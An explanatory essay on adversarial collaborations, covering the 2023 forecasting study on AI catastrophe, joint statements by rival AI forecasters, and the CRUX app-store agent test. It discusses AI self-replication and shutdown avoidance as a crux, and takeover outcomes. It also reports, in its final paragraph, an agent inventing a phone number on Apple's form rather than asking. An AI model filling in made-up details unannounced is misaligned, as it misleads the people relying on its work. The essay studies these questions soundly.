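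The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and threw out every one that any member thought was flawed. The only one left was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence for it. The team then tested possible statements and sources on 2,012 people to find ones that didn't favour either side. In the main studies, a participant might rate the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, or a matching claim about Republican governors and state economies. The participant then read supporting evidence and rated the claim again.

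In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Across all 6,181 people, those who were one standard deviation more conservative shifted at most about one point less, on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who were one standard deviation more extreme shifted 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

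Everyone on the team agrees on these numbers, but they had not agreed beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. As a result, people who think conservatives are more rigid can point to the consistent direction of the results, while people who think the two sides are alike can point to their size. The effects were below what psychologists conventionally call "small", so using that convention as the cut-off would have favoured the view that left and right are alike. The other side might have rejected that cut-off, but the team should have had that argument before anyone knew which side it would help.

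Requiring everyone to approve the measure also had a drawback. Bowes and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the other measures of rigidity, which much of the earlier argument was about. If two AI camps discarded every benchmark that either side distrusted, they could likewise end up with a test that everyone accepts but that has little to do with their dispute.

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger study, which tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through regions at the front and the upper back. Integrated information theory places consciousness in the back of the brain, where information comes together into a single experience. Leading supporters of both theories helped design the study, and independent teams in seven laboratories tested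 256 people using three kinds of brain recording. The consortium preregistered the hypotheses, the analyses and how it would interpret the results. Everyone agreed to accept the outcome, according to *Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025).

Both theories did badly. The researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory requires. They found some conscious content at the front of the brain, as workspace theory predicts, but key features were missing. They also couldn't confirm the burst of activity that workspace theory predicts when an experience ends.

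Neither side gave up its theory, and relations in the field got worse. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, after the initial results came out. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core ideas. The dispute had shifted from brain activity to whether the test was valid, and some of the people now involved hadn't agreed to its design.

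A contest between two theories also can't easily settle a question when there are many others. PsyPost cites one review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader one that counted more than 200. The consortium was preparing a second experiment on the same two theories when it published the first.

### How often people change their minds

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many adversarial collaborations end in agreement. The closest is a survey of participants by Isch and colleagues, who contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects and heard from 29, representing 13 projects. Of those 29, roughly ten (34%) said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) said nobody had, and twelve (41%) gave a more complicated answer.

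No participant said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a project answered. The survey also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs, instead of recording their beliefs before and after the project. On the other hand, the researchers searched for projects in spring 2022, so they missed the income study.

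Participants still liked the method. Most rated the work better than their other research, none rated it worse, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. Serious personal conflict was rare, though arbiters sometimes had to work to prevent it, for instance by negotiating with each side in separate email threads. According to Replication Index, however, the discussion sections of these papers are often indecisive, and the two sides agree only that more research is needed.

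In *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Nelson Cowan and colleagues describe several years of joint experiments on working memory by three laboratories with different theories. Cowan and colleagues don't expect senior researchers to abandon their favourite theories, but rivals' theories may become more alike when the rivals have to explain the same growing body of evidence.

### Why some disputes close

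The success of these projects has not been closely tied to whether the opponents could measure something, get an answer soon and make rival predictions about the same data. The Linda, rigidity and consciousness studies all had measurable outcomes and rival predictions, and students could answer the Linda questions in minutes. The income study, by contrast, succeeded with a hypothesis that both sides had developed together.

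A better explanation may be how much room for argument remains between the data and the claim people care about.

| Dispute | Rival predictions about the same data | Room for argument after the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and happiness | No, a joint hypothesis | Little, because the dispute was about the measured pattern | Both sides accepted one explanation |
| Minority faces | Yes | Less, because the design separated community from brightness | Confidence converged |
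| Linda | Yes | An unforeseen effect of the unrelated categories | Each side kept its own explanation |
| Political rigidity | Yes | No agreed size for a difference that matters | Agreement on the numbers only |
| Consciousness | Yes | Whether the predictions really follow from the theories | Neither side gave up its theory |

Participants in Isch and colleagues' survey tended to stress personality instead, and advised choosing curious, humble opponents. That surely helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. Kahneman was a party to both the Linda and income studies, and Mellers was the neutral third person in both, yet the Linda study ended in disagreement and the income study in a shared answer. Kahneman had a different opponent in the income study and was two decades older, but the question had also changed, from what goes on in people's heads to the shape of a curve.

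With only five cases, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. If the pattern is real, disputes over AI evaluations should vary a lot in how well they suit this method. Ramez Naam's doubt about whether gains on gradable tasks carry over to messy work looks like a good candidate. The two sides could choose a set of messy tasks, agree on who will grade them, and write down what success rate would count as carrying over. A dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century leaves far more room for argument, as the 22 participants in an adversarial collaboration on it found.

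Adversarial collaboration could be too slow even for the good candidates. About 43 months passed between Gayet and colleagues' letter and the joint paper on minority faces. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would double about twelve times in that period. Reanalysing existing data, as the income team did, avoids the wait for a new experiment, but even that team's paper came out about two years after the article that started the dispute. In AI disputes, the opponents would probably need to agree on a test they can rerun on each new model, so that they only negotiate the design once.

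## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 who thought one very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The two sides looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They collected no new data, because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the cruxes had answers due by 2030.

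### Recruitment and procedure

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and two were domain experts. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. To recruit them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then searched more widely.

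All participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that kept annual world economic output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. Moderators joined most of these calls.

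The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out what each person's forecast of catastrophe should be after a "no".

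### Forecasts barely moved

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's hard to say they moved towards the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

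Some changes did come from the discussions. One concerned participant put more weight on AI taking over without quickly killing everyone, which would not count as an existential catastrophe. A sceptic raised a forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, then cut it below its starting point because regulation might stall AI development.

Isch and colleagues found that about a third of participants in other adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, but those projects usually had new experimental results to react to. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The camps might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different worldviews that went beyond AI.

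### Understanding the other side

After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before. The 2023 project addressed this by giving the sceptics reading on AI risk and three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

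At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The lists matched fairly well. Both groups could explain the sceptical arguments that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong first. Both could explain the concerned arguments that progress is fast and that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

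Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the first explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers compared the lists themselves, and a person can list three arguments without understanding why anyone finds them convincing. Also, only the sceptics got the extra reading and the sessions with specialists, so the project was a more thorough test of whether learning the case for danger would persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

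### How to measure a crux

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Let U be an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C a "yes" to the crux question. Then

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe given a yes, and

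D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability forecasts, calculated here with base-10 logarithms. It is how much a person should expect their accuracy score to improve when they replace an old forecast q with a new forecast p, if p is right. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

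In one of their examples, a concerned person puts catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. These two numbers have to average out to the original forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If they averaged 22%, the person would already expect to become less worried and should lower the forecast now.

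The fall to 6.2% has a D of about 0.0536, and the rise to 29.7% has a D of about 0.0025. Weighting them by 0.2 and 0.8 gives a value of information of 0.0127. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.244 for this person, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked out each participant's most informative question, the median was similar for the concerned group, at 5.3% of the maximum, and higher for the sceptics, at 9.5%.

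An alarming event can still have no value as a crux. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the public release of the study's data and code, a sceptic called Eve (all names are aliases) gives a 15% chance that a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks will resolve "yes". A yes would require, among other things, a security breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast of catastrophe is 3% and would stay at 3% after a yes, so the question's value of information for Eve is zero.

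Very low forecasts also limit how much a person can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. If the sceptics' forecasts were coherent, the sceptics could not have expected any question to move them far.

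### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. It starts from their current disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as D(p, q) + D(q, p). That simplifies to the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds:

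J(p, q) = (p − q) · (log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)))

If a and b are the two people's forecasts of catastrophe, then

VOD = J(a, b) − [w · J(a after yes, b after yes) + (1 − w) · J(a after no, b after no)]

where w is a compromise between their probabilities of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that they should expect to disagree less.

The question with the highest value of discrimination asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best crux due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned person. The next best question was the best crux for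 only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs by the share of their disagreement that answering the question would remove. The middle pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
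| Catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their odds of a yes are 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is about 0.466, or 5.35% less than now before rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap to get 21.48 points. (Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is closer to one point than to 1.2.)

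Even this small convergence depends on whose probability of a yes is right. The expected gap is still about 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but falls to about 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, and Blake's forecast hardly changes either way, so the gap narrows only if we give some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely.

A yes would also push this pair further apart, since it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. They would converge only after a no, which can't come until the end of 2030, though a yes could come at any time before then. So the best crux in the study can't narrow this pair's disagreement until more than seven years after the project, except to the extent that Yael becomes less worried as the deadline approaches without a yes.

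Other pairs would behave differently. The median sceptic put the chance of a yes at only 1%, but a yes would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration of dangerous capabilities would affect their views.

### What a yes would mean

Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly everyone agreed a yes would be bad news, but the concerned participants they quote disagree. One would raise their forecast by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be slightly reassured, because a yes would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the danger by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast assuming a yes was 25%, the same as its median before the project began.

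James, a sceptic, argued that a yes answer might not lead to disaster because the models might only barely have the three abilities, they might have no wish to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by improving their safeguards. Two people who imagine different kinds of yes can seem to disagree about what a result implies even when they would react the same way to the same actual event. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect better wording to reduce but not remove it.

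The wording also left much of the judgment to the evaluators. They could demonstrate the abilities in tests that closely resembled real conditions, and would set their own standard for "effective". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study argued that one of the criteria was much harder than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. Unless the camps settle such details in advance, a yes could start another dispute over whether the result is valid.

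### Cruxes that would help less

The table shows the METR question and some of the others. Each value of information is a median, expressed as a share of the maximum. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the middle pair on each question.

| Question | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptical | Value to concerned | Value to sceptical | Expected change in disagreement |
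|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% narrower |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% narrower |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% narrower |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 0.00% | 0.00% | none |
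| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | 1.95% wider |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | 5.34% wider |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | 10.33% wider |

The most informative question due by 2030 for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared, not as a reason to follow the crowd. But the median sceptic would not react if the alignment researchers became less worried. If those researchers didn't change their minds, the concerned group would become more worried and the gap between the groups would grow.

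Participants on both sides considered instrumental convergence important, yet four published demonstrations of it would have moved neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned person. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI evaluations will settle the dispute. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations wouldn't be very difficult to produce. Another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who decided what counted.

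Participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth should raise or lower their forecasts. Ten of the 22 thought growth of more than 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others took it as a sign that people had managed to control AI.

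Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. Several surprising answers together might matter more than one, but the researchers only asked about each question separately. Adding up the percentages for each question wouldn't give the combined effect, because the answers are probably related.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The camps looked more alike when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. A participant suggested asking about these, and the resulting survey covered AI causing extinction, AI misuse or misalignment halving the world's population, and AI severely reducing human well-being.

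| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each entry is a separate median.)

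Rosenberg and colleagues consider this substantial evidence that the camps disagree more about timing and particular outcomes than about whether AI is dangerous. But the medians make the groups look closer than they were, since the median sceptic gave a higher chance of avoiding all these outcomes than at least three quarters of the concerned group did. People can also agree on the total probability while expecting different outcomes. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics.

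Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues report a median answer of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

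The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even very capable AI might leave important tasks that only people could do, as had happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which AI would need to gain control over resources, might take longer to develop than cognitive ones. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

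These are mostly disagreements about causes, the most common kind that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast arguments about existential risk. A study of whether AI progress slows when it depends on physical work might therefore be more useful than another measurement of coding ability.

### Chains of argument

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to think that theoretical arguments with several steps fail when applied to a complicated world. In Blake's words, "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments.

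But several sceptics also made a multi-step argument, that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong. A concerned participant called Teshi pointed out that the two camps often do the same calculation from opposite ends. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then about 3%. If a concerned person thinks survival requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the chance of extinction is about 97%. They could agree on every kind of evidence and still reach very different estimates, because each treats a different outcome as the default.

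The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

This explanation rests mostly on the participants' comments, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as observations, not as a test. The forecasts also provide some support. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%. But the concerned side would choose those experts, so the sceptics' reaction might reflect distrust of the experts as much as distrust of theory.

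### Objections to the study

With 11 people on each side, a few unusual participants could change which question ranked first. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the actual participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's top questions were fairly stable. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many other questions was mostly noise.

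The institute also deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. That was sensible for finding out why they disagreed, but the gap of about 20 points therefore doesn't describe AI experts or forecasters in general. People with firm views may also be the hardest to persuade, so the lack of movement is weak evidence about how the same discussions would affect someone undecided.

Open Philanthropy's role is harder to defend. It paid for the project and recommended both concerned participants and reading material for the sceptics. A panel of its researchers would also judge whether AI had "caused" a catastrophe, and more than 80% of the panel would have to agree. Half of the panel would work on global health and half on long-term risks, which gives some protection against bias, but the usual procedure calls for an arbiter whom both sides trust. The project had a better rule for disputes over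 its question on AI regulation, which would go to a panel of forecasters, with equal numbers recommended by each camp.

The study's definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap between the groups. A future in which AI permanently ruled over a few billion people might not count as a catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, whose views were otherwise like the concerned group's, commented that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues did ask about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, but these answers don't show how their forecasts would compare for a takeover that left most people alive.

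Many sceptics considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues against using single probabilities because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends methods that keep both numbers. On AI risk, this would distinguish a sceptic who is confident of safety from one who sees little evidence of danger. But two people's wide ranges could overlap even if they agree on nothing, so using ranges might hide a dispute instead of settling it.

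The most serious problem for the crux method is that people may not know how they would react to new evidence. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the United States adopted at least four of 12 listed AI policies by 2030, and at about 23% if it didn't. Yet during the two-month project, three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of the political attention AI was getting.

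Forecasts also changed when people spent more time on them. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if that question resolved yes was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The 37% forecast would be a large increase in concern, while 17% would be a decrease. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts as each question resolves would show whether they react as they said they would.

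## Joint statements and joint tests by opposing AI researchers since 2025

The 2023 participants could only exchange arguments and forecasts. Since 2025, some researchers with opposing views have worked together on the nearer-term question of how fast AI will change the world and which tests would show it. Two essays from April 2025 set out their positions.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and each generation helps build a better one. During 2027, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field.

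In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy gradually, because organisations take years to change how they work and AI will need real-world feedback to keep improving. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, and in his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

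The dispute is mostly about the speed of change, which matters for risk because slow change would give people more time to notice problems and fix them.

### A search for near-term disagreements

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Over two days they tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years that events could settle. To their surprise, they found none. They disagreed "wildly" about the long run but had similar expectations for the near term. Similarly, the 2023 study had found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap between its two camps.

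The workshop report suggests why early evidence might not help. According to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, whose authors include Larsen, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how AI would speed up research:

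- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Any remaining bottleneck soon gives way.
- Fizzle: AI does a growing share, but the extra research doesn't produce enough improvement to keep the process going.
- Amdahl's law: AI automates some tasks and not others, so the tasks left to people limit the overall pace.
- Expanding pie: as AI takes over old tasks, further progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do.

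Amdahl's law comes from computer science and has a simple formula. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 0.8, even infinitely fast AI can make research at most five times as fast. In the explosion model, p keeps rising towards 1, so there is no such ceiling.

An early measurement can't distinguish between these models. If research is going 1.7 times as fast as before, AI might be doing about 41% of the work in almost no time (1/0.59 ≈ 1.7). That speedup is consistent with the share later stopping at 50% or reaching 100%.

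Toner and colleagues give examples of how each side can explain away contrary evidence. AI models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools, which developers will soon fix. If AI automates more and more research tasks, those who expect fast progress would expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress would answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

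Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This is a judgment from a workshop rather than a test result. The participants still wanted better data. The report ranks research skills from engineering and running experiments up to having ideas and setting strategy, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the last two.

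### What the two camps agreed on

Carlini then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The essay lists eleven points of agreement. Several are about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

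Many of the shared claims come with a disagreement attached:

| Shared claim | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks in the next few years | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores won't make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
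| Alignment is unsolved | Solving it is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help to manage the effects of AI |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion | Outside bottlenecks would prevent one |

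The disagreement over benchmarks is about construct validity. Both camps accept the scores and agree that they overstate how useful AI is in real work, but disagree about how much. *AI 2027* puts weight on tests such as RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. More RE-Bench scores wouldn't change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because they doubt that such scores predict how well AI would do a researcher's job.

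Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. Anyone can accept that strong AGI would be abnormal without thinking strong AGI is likely. The essay's heading describes benchmarks as "likely" to saturate soon, but its more specific claim is only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. None of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, but someone who puts the chance of that at 20% and someone who puts it at 70% could both sign that statement.

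The policy points are more substantial. Both camps want independent auditors to evaluate advanced systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and no autonomous AI control over critical systems. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, which is a strong statement for anyone who sees AI as a normal technology to sign.

### A shared prediction, one year later

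The authors made one firmer prediction in the essay, that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science".

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other proofs were arriving quickly, and Google had begun producing them too.

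The prediction now looks wrong about mathematics, more than two years before its deadline. One could argue in its defense that Alpoge took part in the Riemann proof and that mathematics isn't an experimental science, but the essay didn't define "independently" or "new science", so these exceptions come after the fact. The prediction could still hold in laboratory sciences, where AI would also have to arrange experiments and interpret messy results.

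As with bridging ranking, agreement between opponents couldn't correct an error they shared, and the two camps had seen the same models and benchmarks. The agreement also hid a difference in confidence. The *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

Those forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, the three medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so the forecasters had already become less certain of a fast timeline by the time of the joint essay. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April, Kokotajlo's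 median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR assessed Anthropic. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

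All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is close to what the joint essay called strong AGI, so at least some of them no longer hold the shared view that it probably won't arrive before 2029.

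In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They also restated their view that AI will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

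The proofs are consistent with this distinction because software can check a mathematical proof line by line. But someone who expects an explosion can see the same proofs as a sign that AI is taking over research. The workshop report had warned about this, although the joint essay made no exception for discoveries that are easy to check.

### CRUX and the breathing app

The joint essay ends by calling for measurements that would show early on which future is coming, and says its authors were still working on them together. Kapoor and Narayanan have since launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project with a similar aim. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, which is to give an AI agent one long, messy real-world task, let people help with incidental obstacles, and study the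 record of what the agent did.

In the essay that launched the project, Kapoor and colleagues describe a team of 17 researchers from universities, government, nonprofits and industry, with "a range of expectations about the future of AI". The team includes Helen Toner of CSET but none of the *AI 2027* authors.

In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy. The test was whether the agent could handle the rest, including Apple's forms, a published privacy policy and the review process. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time.

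The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, it found a cheaper way to check, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

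People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent lost track of where its login details were stored. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the team only discovered later in the logs. The app's sound switch does nothing.

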